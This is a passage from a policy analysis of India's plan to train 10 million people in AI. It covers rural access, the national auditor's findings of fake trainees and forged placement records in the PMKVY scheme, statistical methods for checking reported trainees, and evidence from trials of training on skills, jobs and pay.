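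Local centres with facilitators could help the most, because they provide a device and someone to ask for help. Ganguly and colleagues found that 20.4% of households using digital services needed help from someone outside the household, rising to 32% among households where nobody had any education.

India's rural digital literacy scheme, PMGDISHA, taught people to use a computer or smartphone, largely through village Common Services Centres. It reported training 63.9 million people, according to Bose. The scheme ran for about seven years, so it trained roughly 9 million people a year, close to the 10 million Modi promised. If the count is sound, the centres can handle the numbers, but they would still need time to prepare trainers and material.

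A smaller network, the Jan Shikshan Sansthans, already reaches people whom online courses miss. These local institutes teach trades such as tailoring, embroidery and food processing. According to an evaluation reported by Careers360, 82% of their trainees were women, 55% had studied no further than Class 10 and 60% had earned nothing before joining. The institutes trained 3.65 million people between 2018 and March 2026, or around 450,000 a year. Even if every trainee had an AI lesson, that would meet less than 5% of the target, and some trainees are over 29. The lesson could still be useful, because the institutes' products are now sold on a website called UdyamKart. A woman who sells embroidery there could learn to draft a listing with AI and check it for mistakes.

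Reaching 1 million rural women through centres would take about 33,000 groups of 30. If each facilitator taught a new group each week and two women shared each tablet, the government would need around 670 facilitators and 10,000 tablets, which are small numbers for a country of India's size. Persuading families to let the women come may be harder. Hiring women as facilitators and holding sessions in the daytime, close to home, would probably help.

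### What the 86% from smaller cities leaves out

FutureSkills PRIME offers the best evidence that online training already reaches a wide range of people. Kashmir Life reported in August 2026 that, according to the government, 86% of the programme's participants are from tier-2 and tier-3 cities and 41% are women. QS takes the 86% figure as a sign that a broad-based programme is possible.

The 86% figure does show that the platform reaches people outside Delhi, Mumbai and Bengaluru. But "tier 2" is a loose label that often includes Jaipur and Lucknow, state capitals with around 3 million people each. A 20-year-old engineering student in Lucknow with a laptop and a hostel internet connection would count towards the 86%. MeitY's broader training scheme aims for only 25% of learners to come from such cities, according to IIPA, a public administration institute in Delhi, so either the ministry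 has done extremely well or its target was low.

Villages do not appear in the figure. If the other 14% are from the largest cities, then either nobody on the platform is from a village or the platform counts villagers under the nearest town. It is also unclear whether the platform counts students from villages who attend college in a city by their home or by their college.

The 41% for women is respectable, but readers cannot tell from it how many of these women live in villages or are outside education, or whether they finish at the same rate as the men. FutureSkills PRIME began as a way to retrain technology workers, so women with degrees and office jobs could make up most of the 41%.

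Participation also varies by state. Tamil Nadu has about six times the population of Jammu and Kashmir but had 205 times as many people enrolled or trained in the platform's AI and big data courses (161,190 compared with 786).

MeitY could ask learners for their sex, home PIN code, and current study or work when they register, then publish how many rural women enrolled, finished and passed each month, and how many of them were outside education. A separate target for rural women outside education, even a modest one such as 1 million of the 10 million, would give officials a reason to pay for the tablets and facilitators, because enrolling more college students would not help them meet it.

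## Checking that reported trainees are real

Publishing how many rural women passed each month would help only if the underlying records were reliable. PMKVY is the best guide to how reliable such records are, because it also had targets in the millions and the national auditor has examined its data. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Skill Development under Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana* (2025) covers a period in which the scheme reported training 13.7 million people and certifying 11 million, against a target of 13.2 million. The auditors concluded that the scheme's bank records gave no adequate assurance of who the participants were.

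### What the auditors examined

The audit covers PMKVY's first three phases, from July 2015 to March 2022. The auditors did most of the work between July and December 2022, then returned to MSDE's data from August to October 2024. They read the files of MSDE and the National Skill Development Corporation, which ran most of the scheme. They also analysed the Skill India Portal, the database where training companies registered trainees and reported results.

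They also chose eight states for closer study. In seven of them, they sampled 47 districts and 90 training centres with classes under way, and surveyed 1,045 trainees. Uttar Pradesh, the eighth, had no classes running at the time.

The database analysis covers nearly everyone the scheme certified, so it is stronger evidence than the visits, which could only reach centres that were supposed to be open in late 2022.

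| What the auditors checked | Problem cases | Out of | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank account field blank, zero or "null" | 9,066,264 | 9,590,801 people certified in phases two and three | 95% |
| Mobile number shared with another trainee | 1,056,475 | The same 9,590,801 people | 11% |
| Class not using the required biometric attendance | 85,950 | 98,488 classes from April 2018 | 87% |
| Inspection report without location data | 1,232 | 1,463 reports | 84% |
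| Training centre closed when auditors arrived | 4 | 90 centres | 4% |

### Trainees nobody could contact

Among the half a million people whose bank account field was filled in, some had account numbers such as 11111111111, and 2,106 shared a single account. One mobile number was listed for 6,759 trainees. For about 3.6 million people, the email field contained "Migrated data", presumably left over from a move between computer systems.

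Missing details like these do not prove that a trainee was invented, but they make it very hard to find out. The auditors sent emails and text messages to 4,330 people certified between 2019 and 2021, and 1,581 of the emails bounced. They received only 171 replies, 131 of which came from the same email address or from addresses belonging to the training companies. The other 40, equal to under 1% of the people contacted, could have come from independent trainees. The auditors abandoned the survey and did not estimate how many of the 11 million were real.

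The missing details also cost trainees money. The scheme owed 500 rupees to each person it certified in the second and third phases. Around 36% have still not received it, according to *Skill Development under PM Kaushal Vikas Yojana*, a summary for the research group PRS Legislative Research (Choudhary, 2026).

### Photographs, inspections and closed centres

The worst evidence comes from a part of the scheme that involved no training, in which "best-in-class" employers certified skills their own workers already had. This part produced 1.26 million certificates, about 11% of the total.

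One of these employers, Neelima Moving Pictures, certified 33,493 people in eight states for roles such as actor, dancer and camera operator. Its LinkedIn page listed two to ten employees. The auditors looked at photographs from 24 of its batches and found the same pictures used for different batches in different states. When they objected, the ministry sent new evidence for the 812 people in those batches, but provided photographs of only 694 and identity details for only 132. Some of the new photographs were also duplicates.

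Another employer, the Jaipur Cultural Society, claimed 56,203 certificates. Its proof included press cuttings in which someone had erased the training centre's name and typed in others. One cutting was dated 31 February 2020.

Inspections should have caught this, but 45 inspection reports reused photographs from other reports. The auditors also found 80 cases in which an inspector had apparently visited more than one state on the same day. One inspector reported 19 inspections in eight states on 21 February 2020.

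The auditors concentrated on the media industry because it had the most certificates of this kind, so these cases show how easily false evidence got through, but not how common it was across PMKVY. Ordinary training also had problems. In Bihar, three of the ten sampled centres were closed, and the state agency paid 572,000 rupees towards classes at one of them after the auditors pointed out that it was shut. Assessments in the eight states took place up to 1,270 days after the training ended. Bihar, Odisha and Rajasthan also let people take assessments without the minimum 70% attendance.

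### The ministry's reply

MSDE defended the contact details by saying that its guidelines had never required a unique phone number or email address, and that many trainees were farmers, construction workers and women who were unlikely to have email. This is a fair explanation for the blanks, since nearly half of young rural women still cannot use email. But the ministry had dropped the requirement without adding another way to trace people.

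Its answer on the photographs was weaker. It attributed most of the duplicates to upload errors and, for three batches, relayed the explanation that the people pictured were brothers. It said there was no financial irregularity because it had paid each certified person only once, through a bank account linked to Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number. But receiving 500 rupees doesn't show that a person learned anything, and the payment record is no evidence about the 36% who were never paid.

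For PMKVY's fourth version, which began in 2023, the ministry reported a number of changes:

- Trainees register through Aadhaar, which fills in their name, date of birth and photograph. Trainers and assessors have verified identities too.
- Inspectors have individual logins, and their app no longer accepts pictures from the phone's gallery.
- The ministry has dropped certification by "best-in-class" employers, and people who already have a skill must now attend some training before assessment.
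- It issued a standard procedure for assessments in February 2025.

The identity checks seem to be working. Among 945,000 people certified under the fourth version by October 2024, the auditors found 2,263 repeated mobile numbers, or about 0.2%, compared with 11% of people before. Ending the employer certificates also removes the source of the most blatant fakes.

About 60% of the 945,000 still had a blank or repeated email address, and 118,000 were below the minimum age for their course. The regulator removed most of the age limits in May 2025, which gets rid of the violations without improving the checks. By January 2025, 85% of trainees were registered for biometric attendance, but registration does not show that they attended. The auditors did not examine how the fourth version works in practice, so nobody outside the ministry has tested whether its new inspections are carried out honestly.

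The ministry also promised to track people for a year after certification, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's press release on its audit, *CAG Audit Report on Skill Development under Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana* (2025). But in July 2026 the skills minister told the Lok Sabha that the fourth version "does not monitor placements", IANS reported in *Over 1.11 Crore Certified Under PMKVY, Minister Highlights* (2026). The ministry could still be tracking something other than jobs, but asking about work is the most obvious reason to call a former trainee. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee took up the audit on 4 June 2026, according to ANI's *PAC to Examine CAG Reports on Andaman Medical Institute* (2026), so the ministry may have to explain more.

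### Why providers inflate the numbers

In PMKVY's second phase, training companies received 50% of their fee after enrolment, 30% after certification and 20% after the trainee found a job. A company could therefore collect 80% by enrolling trainees and getting them through the assessment. Adding a few extra names to a class brought in more money at almost no cost, and the company itself entered the names in the database.

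The bodies that should have checked the trainees often had an interest in high numbers too. Sector skill councils, the industry bodies that set standards and award certificates, earned 800 to 1,200 rupees for each person certified by a "best-in-class" employer. The councils for media, construction and domestic work also acted as training providers. When the auditors asked how one inspector could be in several states at once, the ministry replied that the council concerned had only one login, which meant the supposedly independent inspections had gone through an account held by the body being inspected.

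Feedback from trainees could have exposed much of this. The guidelines required it from every trainee at the final assessment, but by September 2022 the ministry had feedback from only 73,100 people, less than 1% of those certified.

Headcount targets distort honest programmes as well. In June 2018 the committee in charge of PMKVY found that it would need another 66 billion rupees to meet its target for proper courses. It cut the central target for those courses from 3.95 million to about 3 million and raised the target for certifying existing skills from 4 million to 6.8 million, because certification was cheaper. Poor planning made this easier, since the ministry never produced a national skill plan showing which jobs needed people. The five industries with over 60% of the projected need for new workers got only 23% of the new training. The 10 million target creates the same incentive to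 replace proper courses with cheaper certification.

Kantha wants the government to judge skill programmes by jobs instead of certificates. That would be a better goal, but companies can forge job records too. The auditors asked three firms in Kerala about 49 trainees whom training companies had reported as hired, and the firms confirmed five.

This kind of forgery continues. In August 2026 the Patna High Court upheld a three-year ban on an agency that had fabricated placement records in a rural skills scheme, according to LiveLaw's *Patna High Court Upholds 3-Year Blacklisting Of DDU-GKY Agency* (2026). In October, trainees in a Madhya Pradesh scheme denied having the jobs listed for them, and two employers called the appointment letters fake, according to Nai Dunia's *PM अभ्युदय योजना में घोटाला* (2026).

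Newspaper reports conflict on whether the Madhya Pradesh agencies were paid. Nai Dunia reported that the state had withheld the money, while another newspaper claimed that the state's training council had paid tens of millions of rupees without verifying the placements. The central ministry responsible responded to that claim, according to Odisha Diary's *Ministry Of Social Justice And Empowerment Issues Factual Report* (2026).

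A free online course that pays nobody per learner removes most of the financial motive to fake trainees, but not the pressure to look good. A college principal or district official with a quota could have staff register a whole year group and click through the videos for them, or use an AI agent to do it faster.

### A checking procedure for the 10 million

The procedure starts with the shared learner ID, which the government needs anyway to count each person once. In MeitY's own skill schemes, auditors found 446 cases in a database of 478,000 in which people with the same name, date of birth, photograph and parents had certificates under different IDs, according to ThePrint. That is only about 0.1%, but such a strict match would miss anyone who spelled their name differently the second time.

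Checking trainees puts their privacy at risk. Private training companies could see PMKVY trainees' personal data, and the National Skill Development Corporation told the auditors in 2022 that it had received no instructions from the ministry on data security. For the AI courses, the platforms could replace each learner's ID with a random code that stays the same across platforms before sending results to the office that counts trainees. A separate office would hold phone numbers, use them only for checks and delete them after a fixed period, perhaps two years.

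Whoever teaches a course should not also decide who passes. For an online course, an outside body could write the questions, run the test and send the results straight to the office that counts trainees. This would add delay. In the eight states that the auditors studied, about half of PMKVY's classes got their certificates late, and a one-year programme cannot wait that long for results.

Supervising everybody's test would be too expensive. At the 800 to 1,200 rupees that the councils received per person, testing 10 million people would cost 8 to 12 billion rupees, at least five times the 2026–27 budget of FutureSkills PRIME. Supervising a random sample of 10,000 people who had already passed online would cost 8 to 12 million rupees. The testing body would invite them to take a similar test at a centre and pay for their travel. If only 60% passed again, the government could estimate that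 about 6 million of the 10 million people who passed online would pass a supervised test. Some people would fail because they had forgotten the material, so the second test should follow within a few weeks.

An even cheaper check is to phone certificate holders. Every month, an organisation with no stake in the result would call a random sample. The interviewer should ask when they took the course, in which language and on whose device, and have them describe something they learned, because people can easily be coached to say yes to "Did you complete the training?" At half an hour per person, including failed attempts, 1,000 people would take 500 hours, or about three months' work for one interviewer. The main drawback is that people may not answer an unknown number, or may mistake the call for a scam.

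Finally, the government should publish the number of enrolments, passes and confirmed trainees for each course in each district, so that outsiders can spot odd patterns for free. In PMKVY data, for example, all 5,444 people certified as fitness trainers by one employer in Rajasthan were in a single district, Churu, which any local journalist could have looked into. The tables should leave out very small groups, in which neighbours might recognise a person who failed. People would also use the tables to rank districts, giving district officials another reason to inflate their figures, so it would be unwise to publish them without the call-backs.

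### If 850 out of 1,000 people confirm

Suppose the government reports 10 million certificate holders, interviewers reach all of a random sample of 1,000, and 850 confirm the training. The best estimate is that 85% of the certificates, or 8.5 million, are genuine. The margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 1,000) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points.

The true figure is therefore probably between 8.28 and 8.72 million. The size of the programme hardly affects the margin of error, so a sample of 1,000 would be about as precise, in percentage terms, for a programme of 1 million.

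A sample of 1,000 is too small to find out where the problem is, though. India has more than 760 districts, so the sample would include one or two people from each. Interviewers would need to reach 1,000 people in each of the 36 states and territories to get the same precision for each one, which would take about nine full-time interviewers a year.

In practice they would never reach everybody. If they reached 600 of the 1,000 and 510 of those confirmed, the rate would still be 85%, and an official who ignored the other 400 would still announce 8.5 million. But nobody knows whether those 400 took the course. If all of them did, the true figure is 9.1 million, and if none did, it is 5.1 million. That gap of 4 million is about nine times as wide as the range from the margin of error.

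Phoning more people would not help. With 100,000 calls and the same response rate, the margin of error would shrink to 0.3 points, but the number of real trainees could still be anywhere from 5.1 to 9.1 million. There is good reason to suspect that some of the people who don't answer were invented, but many real trainees will have changed their number or be using a brother's phone, so it would be unfair to count all 400 people who didn't answer as fake.

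Interviewers could pick 100 of the 400 missing people at random and visit them at home, counting anyone they could not trace as unconfirmed. If 60 of the 100 confirmed their training, the best estimate would be that 240 of the 400 were genuine trainees. Adding the 510 confirmed by phone gives 750 out of 1,000, or 7.5 million nationally. The margin of error would be about 4.3 percentage points, nearly double the earlier margin, and home visits across India would cost far more than phone calls. Even so, 7.5 million, give or take 430,000, is much more trustworthy than 8.5 million with a small margin that ignores the 400 missing people.

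## Testing whether training improves skills, jobs and pay

Even if interviewers confirmed that 7.5 million people had taken an AI course, that would not show whether the course had helped them. Whether they learned something, changed how they work, or found a job or better pay are separate questions that need separate evidence, because someone can pass a test and never use AI again, or use it every day for the same salary.

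Of skills, jobs and pay, the government could properly measure only skills by August 2027, because trainees can take a test on the last day of a course. Someone who finishes that month may not see a change in pay until 2028.

### Uttar Pradesh's test of 50,000 students

Uttar Pradesh has already tested students on a course about as long as YUVA AI for All. The state's skill mission teaches the four-hour course, called AI for All, in secondary schools under Project Praveen. About 50,000 students took a statewide exam on it and scored an average of 70.41 out of 100, according to Webdunia's *योगी सरकार का Project Praveen बना मिसाल*. Hindustan Times' *Uttar Pradesh govt's ‘AI for All’ course sees 50,000 students* (2026) presents the average as an achievement in its headline.

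The average score alone cannot show how much students learned from the course, because neither report mentions a test beforehand. The course added about five points if students could already have scored 65, but about 40 if they would have scored 30.

The Week (2026) reported on a much smaller test in Dehradun, where 20 pupils' average score rose from 49% to 70% after three days of AI-assisted biology lessons. Their final score was almost the same as Uttar Pradesh's, but the first score shows that they improved by 21 points. It is still unclear how much of that was due to the AI, since three days of ordinary lessons on microbes would also have taught them something. If a similar class with an ordinary teacher had gone from 49% to 62%, the AI would account for only eight of the 21 points.

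Uttar Pradesh's average also leaves out most of the students who were supposed to take the course. The state made the course mandatory for more than 200,000 students in 1,200 schools, according to KNN India's *UP Introduces AI Training For Class IX–XII Students Under Project Praveen* (2026), so only about a quarter took the exam. Those students may have come from the better-run schools. If the rest would have averaged 50, the overall average would be about 55.

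The state could fix most of this cheaply the next time it teaches the course. It could hold a lottery in which half the schools are picked to take the exam just before the course and the rest take it just after. The difference between the two groups' average scores would be a fair estimate of what students learned, and nobody would miss the course or take the exam twice. With 40 pupils from each school, about 67 schools in each half would be enough to detect a fairly small gain of 0.2 standard deviations, assuming that 15% of the variation in scores is between schools.

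### Experiments on short AI training

Courses tend to look best when researchers only compare people before and after. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) reports that ratings for correctly acknowledging AI's help rose from 2.12 to 4.12, a gain of 2.4 standard deviations, and ratings for verifying AI's output rose by one point. These gains are very large for any course, but every assignment included a template for acknowledging AI, so students had practised what the first rating measured.

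The gains were smaller in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), an experiment with a control group. Participants learned about AI by playing the part of a language model in training. They scored 55.22 on an AI literacy scale, about 7% higher than the control group's 51.44. The largest gain was in data literacy. There was no clear difference in AI ethics or in recognising persuasion by AI, which arguably matter most to the public. If participants rated themselves, as is common on such scales, part of the overall gain could be greater confidence rather than greater knowledge.

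Teaching people to use a chatbot may help them learn more than just giving them access to one. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which 95 undergraduates reviewed construction engineering with lecture slides, with an AI assistant, or with the assistant and a structured method for writing prompts, then took a test without AI. Students taught the prompting method scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than those with slides, while those with only the assistant scored 0.09 higher. With about 32 students in each group, either estimate could be off by half a standard deviation, but the difference between them is too large to dismiss.

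A longer trial, reported in *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), randomly assigned students in a compulsory introductory computer science course at a North American university to one of four versions of a lab on using AI. Brief instruction made students' prompts more focused on learning. This changed how they used AI, but they may not have learned any more programming as a result.

The trial's tests are worth copying. Students took the first two at home, where they could use a chatbot. About six weeks after the lab, they took the third on paper, supervised and without AI. An unsupervised quiz at the end of YUVA AI for All would have the same weakness as the take-home tests.

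In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), participants took a baseline test, then spent a short, fixed period, such as three working days, teaching themselves with or without AI. The gains from AI depended on how well people could write prompts and check the answers, not on their grades. This suggests a mass course could help more than just the top students. However, the study randomly assigned people to learning programmes, not to skill levels, so those who were good at prompting may have differed in other ways.

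A few hours of good teaching can probably improve how people use AI. However, none of the trials above tested YUVA AI for All, and most studied university students, who are likely to be more comfortable with written instructions than many people taking the Indian course.

### Whether people work differently

Researchers have much less evidence about what people do after a course ends. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026), a rare study of this question, used more than 17,000 chatbot messages to follow 87 university educators who took an online AI literacy course. The educators' own testing did not match how the eventual users behaved, so a teacher can evidently complete a course on evaluating AI and still fail to anticipate what other people will type.

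Access to AI changes some work habits. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports a six-month experiment by Microsoft and 66 large firms, in which half of 7,137 workers received Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Those with Copilot spent less time on email and finished documents somewhat faster, but did not spend significantly less time in meetings. Workers could change how they handled email and documents on their own, whereas shortening a meeting needs everybody's agreement. Microsoft sells Copilot, and the experiment tested access to it rather than training.

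Danish data suggest that training encourages people to use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women in the use of chatbots, which was smaller where employers offered training. But they found no net gain in earnings or hours among chatbot users. *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (2026), a review covering seven countries, similarly finds that although workers report saving a few per cent of their hours, this has not yet led to higher measured output, earnings or employment.

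To test whether learners in India use what they were taught, interviewers could visit a sample of them three months after the course and give them a realistic task. For example, they could show each learner a chatbot's answer that gives the wrong age limit for a scholarship, and see whether the learner checks the limit before filling in the form. This would be much more informative than asking whether learners "feel confident" using AI.

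### Five placement rates for one scheme

PMKVY has the longest Indian record on jobs. Its first three versions certified 11.1 million people, and MSDE counts 2,437,887 as placed in jobs. The second number shouldn't be divided by the first, as Mukherjee does in *Only 22% of candidates trained under PMKVY secured employment, shows data*, because the ministry tracked placements only for the short-term courses. The 11.1 million also includes people certified for skills they already had, many of whom were already working.

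The Comptroller and Auditor General's (CAG) *Report No. 20 of 2025* (2025) uses the right denominator, the number of people certified. It counts 2.318 million placements among 5.614 million people certified in short-term courses and special projects, or 41.3%, though CAG's findings on fake trainees raise doubts about these records too. The ministry's more recent figures give 42.8%, according to Kashmir Life's *Over 1.22 Lakh Candidates Trained Under PMKVY in Jammu Kashmir*.

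Two other published rates are harder to explain. Careers360 reported that 57% had been placed. Dividing placements from all three versions by the number of people certified in only the second and third gives that figure, so someone probably left out the first version's 1.33 million. Business Today (2026) reported only 7%, from a government dashboard, and Free Press Journal put the number trained at over 2.85 million.

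| Reported rate | People placed | Divided by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 57% | 2.44 million | Probably 4.28 million certified in short-term courses, versions 2 and 3 |
| 42.8% | 2.44 million | 5.69 million certified in short-term courses, versions 1 to 3 |
| 41.3% | 2.32 million | 5.61 million certified in short-term courses and special projects, versions 1 to 3 |
| 22% | 2.44 million | 11.1 million certified in any way, versions 1 to 3 |
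| 7% | About 200,000 | 2.85 million trained, probably under version 4 |

Business Today described the 7% as covering several versions, but 200,000 placements cannot include the 2.44 million from the first three. The number trained is close to the fourth version's total. The government does not monitor placements under that version, so the 7% probably reflects missing records more than how many people found work.

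The overall placement rate was about 41%, but it was 16.7% in the first version of the scheme, 51.1% in the second and 13.5% in the third. The ministry blamed the pandemic for low placement, which may explain the low rate in the third version but not in the first. In the state-run part of the scheme, the rate was 49% in Assam and 0.7% in Rajasthan, where 161 of 24,321 certified people were reported as placed. The central database showed 12,616 placements in Uttar Pradesh's part of the scheme, but the state agency had no record of them.

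"Placed" was also loosely defined. Self-employed tailors made up about 233,000 of the placements, or one in ten. As proof of self-employment, the training centre only had to provide a letter from the trainee, and the guidelines did not define which jobs qualified. Some of those tailors presumably have thriving businesses, but others may have simply kept sewing for their families, as they did before the course.

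### Why version 4 does not monitor placements

Chaudhary told the Lok Sabha in July 2026 that placements were not monitored because the fourth version focuses on letting trainees choose varied careers, according to *Over 1.11 Crore Certified Under PMKVY, Minister Highlights*. Business Today adds that some people start a business or continue studying after a course, and that the government did not want to treat a job as the only sign of success. The ministry's promised year of follow-up is therefore supposed to cover further study and training as well as employment.

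The ministry could still report separately how many trainees are employed, self-employed, studying or out of work after a year. Students who go on to college would then reasonably not be counted as failures. The ministry also wouldn't have to pay training companies for placements, a practice there was good reason to end because it encouraged them to forge job letters. *Govt trained 1.64 crore under PMKVY since 2015* (Parthiban, 2025) reports that a parliamentary panel had already flagged the missing data in March 2025.

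An official evaluation in 2025 found that 45.4% of short-course trainees in the scheme's fourth version were employed or self-employed after training, up from 26.6% before, Kashmir Life reported. About 41% reported higher incomes. However, people often sign up for a course when they are out of work, and many would have found a job within a year anyway. Kashmir Life's report mentions no comparison group, so the rise of almost 19 percentage points is probably a large overestimate of the scheme's effect.

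The second version had a better evaluation, because NSDC's *Impact Evaluation of Short Term Training & RPL Components Under PMKVY 2.0* (2025) compares incomes and employment across several groups. According to IBEF, trained people reported average monthly incomes 15% higher than people who did not take part. But participants chose to enrol, and people who seek out a course may earn more even without it.

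### What randomised trials of vocational training found

Trials that offer places by lottery avoid this problem, and their results are more modest. David McKenzie's *How Effective Are Active Labor Market Policies in Developing Countries?* (2017) reviewed trials and found that offering people vocational training raised employment by an average of 2.3 percentage points. A newer Inter-American Development Bank review of 40 programmes found a gain of 2.6 points, according to the blog Live in the Future. So for every 100 people offered a course, two or three find work who would not have found it otherwise. PMKVY could have a 41% placement rate and still raise employment by only two or three points, if most of the people it placed would have found work anyway.

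Some courses do much better. Pushkar Maitra and Subha Mani's *Learning and Earning* (2017) reports a trial of a subsidised tailoring course for women from poor households in Delhi. Six months after the course, women offered a place were six percentage points more likely to be employed than the control group and earned about 150% more a month. The percentage is large partly because many women in the control group earned nothing. The gains were still there after 18 months.

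A trial in Uganda bears more directly on whether the government should aim for certificates or jobs. *Tackling Youth Unemployment* (Livia Alfonsi, Oriana Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) followed 1,700 young workers for about four years. Some had been offered six months of training inside a firm, and others six months at a vocational school that gave certificates. Firm training helped people sooner, but its benefits faded. The school's graduates took longer to benefit but eventually did better, because they could show their certificate to another employer after losing a job. Those certificates took six months to earn, however, and an employer has little reason to give the same weight to a certificate from a 4.5-hour course.

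### Job-linked training or a headcount

Kantha argues that Modi's target of training 10 million people is the wrong priority when employers consider only 46% of ITI students and 33% of polytechnic students employable, figures she takes from the India Skills Report. She accepts that India needs AI skills and thinks many existing courses can include AI lessons, but concludes that "a real push for job-linked skill development" would matter much more to young people.

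Her best Indian example might be DDU-GKY, the rural skills scheme in which one agency forged placement records. According to ThePrint, an evaluation of 5,000 of its trainees found that over 65% had been placed in jobs, nearly 87% of them in the trade they had studied. That placement rate is far above PMKVY's, but the evaluation, as reported, has no comparison group. A parliamentary committee also wants the scheme to measure how long people keep their jobs.

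Young people may not want what employers offer, even when a programme is linked to employers. The prime minister's internship scheme posted 400,822 opportunities in three rounds, but only 20% of the candidates who received offers joined, according to Business Standard's *PM Internship Scheme* (2026). Candidates cited factors such as relocation and pay. Business Standard's *Govt skilling programmes struggle to produce workplace-ready talent* (2026) describes a report by the staffing company Gi Group, which found that only a quarter of participants in government skill programmes got full-time jobs where they had trained, and that many lacked practical experience.

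The government replies that AI makes skills more valuable. The headline of a 2026 Hindustan Times article, *India’s skills will protect jobs from AI*, summarises Modi's argument. In an article that IANS summarised in November, Chaudhary argued that demand for highly skilled workers rises as employers adopt AI. He cited an estimate that AI had created about a million jobs in the United States, compared with about 200,000 layoffs blamed on it.

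Some of Chaudhary's evidence supports Kantha more than the headcount. Many of those new American jobs are for electricians, technicians and installers at data centres, who need trade skills much more than lessons on writing prompts. He also cited a survey that found 80% of employees in India already use AI several times a week. If that is right, a basic course would probably add little for many office workers and more for people who have not yet found a job. Chaudhary acknowledged that recent graduates face their hardest job market in years.

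How much AI has contributed to that is disputed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records and reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but the firms that had adopted AI did not drive it, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible. The review of seven countries, which did not include India, found little large-scale job loss but lists the erosion of opportunities for younger workers among the main risks.

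*AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (Stephany, Teutloff and Leone, 2026) provides some evidence, from a hiring experiment, that AI skills help people get hired. Firpo and colleagues found no automatic increase in interview invitations for entry-level applicants with AI qualifications, but they ran their experiment in 2021, before ChatGPT, when few employers were looking for such skills.

A skill on a CV is also worth more when other applicants lack it. If 10 million people hold the same certificate, it will help few of them stand out, although they may still do their jobs better. Kantha therefore seems right that a basic course is a weak way to get people into work. The course is still worth teaching because people who use AI anyway should know when not to trust it, but that doesn't justify promising them jobs.

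### How long an AI skill lasts

The tools will also change before many learners get to use what they learned. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person, and counts a model as able to complete it if the model succeeds half the time. At that pace, the length would grow about tenfold during Modi's one-year plan.

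METR's tasks are mostly software work, and its doubling time doesn't measure how quickly human skills become outdated, but it is still a reason to be careful about which lessons to fund. YUVA AI for All's prompt formula and tool demonstrations will probably date quickly, because newer models can often interpret poorly worded requests and a tool's interface may have changed by the time someone watches the demonstration.

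Knowing that AI can make up facts, or that it isn't safe to type a bank password into a chatbot, should stay useful for much longer. Checking AI's work could even become more important as AI takes on longer tasks, but it also becomes harder. A shopkeeper can read through a letter drafted by AI, but would struggle to check a year's accounts prepared by an AI agent. A course that taught people to check only short pieces of work, such as letters, would need new material.

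The final test in *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* came after a six-week delay, which is too short to see this happen. MeitY could retest a sample of learners after six and 12 months, each time with the tools people are using then. If scores on prompts fell but scores on checking held up, the ministry would know to shorten the module on prompts.

### How large a trial of employment would need to be

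Suppose 40% of young people would have a job a year from now without a course, and the government wants to know whether the course raises this to 43%. That would be slightly better than the average result in McKenzie's review. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. The number of people needed in each group is

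(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.43 × 0.57) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,200.

A trial of 8,400 people would be manageable, but the calculation assumes that everyone in one group completes the course and nobody in the other does. Anyone can watch YUVA AI for All on YouTube, so the government cannot keep the second group from taking it. All it could do is invite the first group and not the second.

If 30% of the invited people and 10% of the others completed the course, the invitation would have raised completion by 20 percentage points. A three-point effect on the fifth of people who completed the course because they were invited would then become a difference of only 0.6 points between the groups. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a difference one-fifth as large takes 25 times as many people, or about 105,000 in each group.

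Phoning all 210,000 people for half an hour each would take about 50 interviewers a year. The government could instead match the two groups to provident fund records, which show who has a formal job. That would be much cheaper but miss most informal work, including that of the self-employed tailor and the shopkeeper's daughter.

A stronger offer would help more than a larger sample. Reminder messages barely raise completion, so even 20 points might be optimistic for an invitation. A place in a class with a facilitator might raise completion by 60 points, and the trial would then need about 11,700 people in each group. The simplest way to run it would be at local centres that have more applicants than places:

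1. Publish the main outcomes in advance, so that nobody can choose the most flattering one later.
2. Give all applicants a short test, and ask about their work and pay.
3. Draw lots for places now, and promise everybody else a place after a year.
4. Give both groups a supervised test when the first classes end and again six months later.
5. Ask both groups about work and pay after 12 months, before the second group starts, and try equally hard to find people in each.

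A trial in schools would need to draw lots among schools rather than individual pupils, because classmates would share what they learned. *Using Generative AI Well*, a registered trial, does this with 74 schools and about 2,200 students. Half the schools add a 90-minute AI workshop before the usual lesson on job applications, and researchers will study the students' move from school to work. If 40% of students would have found a job anyway, a trial of this size could reliably detect only a rise of at least about six percentage points, and similarities among students in the same school would raise that minimum.

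Even a successful trial could mislead a government that plans to train millions, because trained applicants may get jobs that untrained ones would otherwise have had, leaving total employment unchanged. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues found signs of this in France by varying the share of jobseekers who received help in different areas. India could test for it by offering places to a quarter of applicants in some districts and three-quarters in others, then checking whether applicants without a place did worse in the districts where a larger share had one.

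A trial that measures learning can be far smaller. Detecting a gain of 0.2 standard deviations on a test takes about 400 people in each group if everyone follows their assignment, or about 10,000 in each group if an invitation raises completion by only 20 percentage points.

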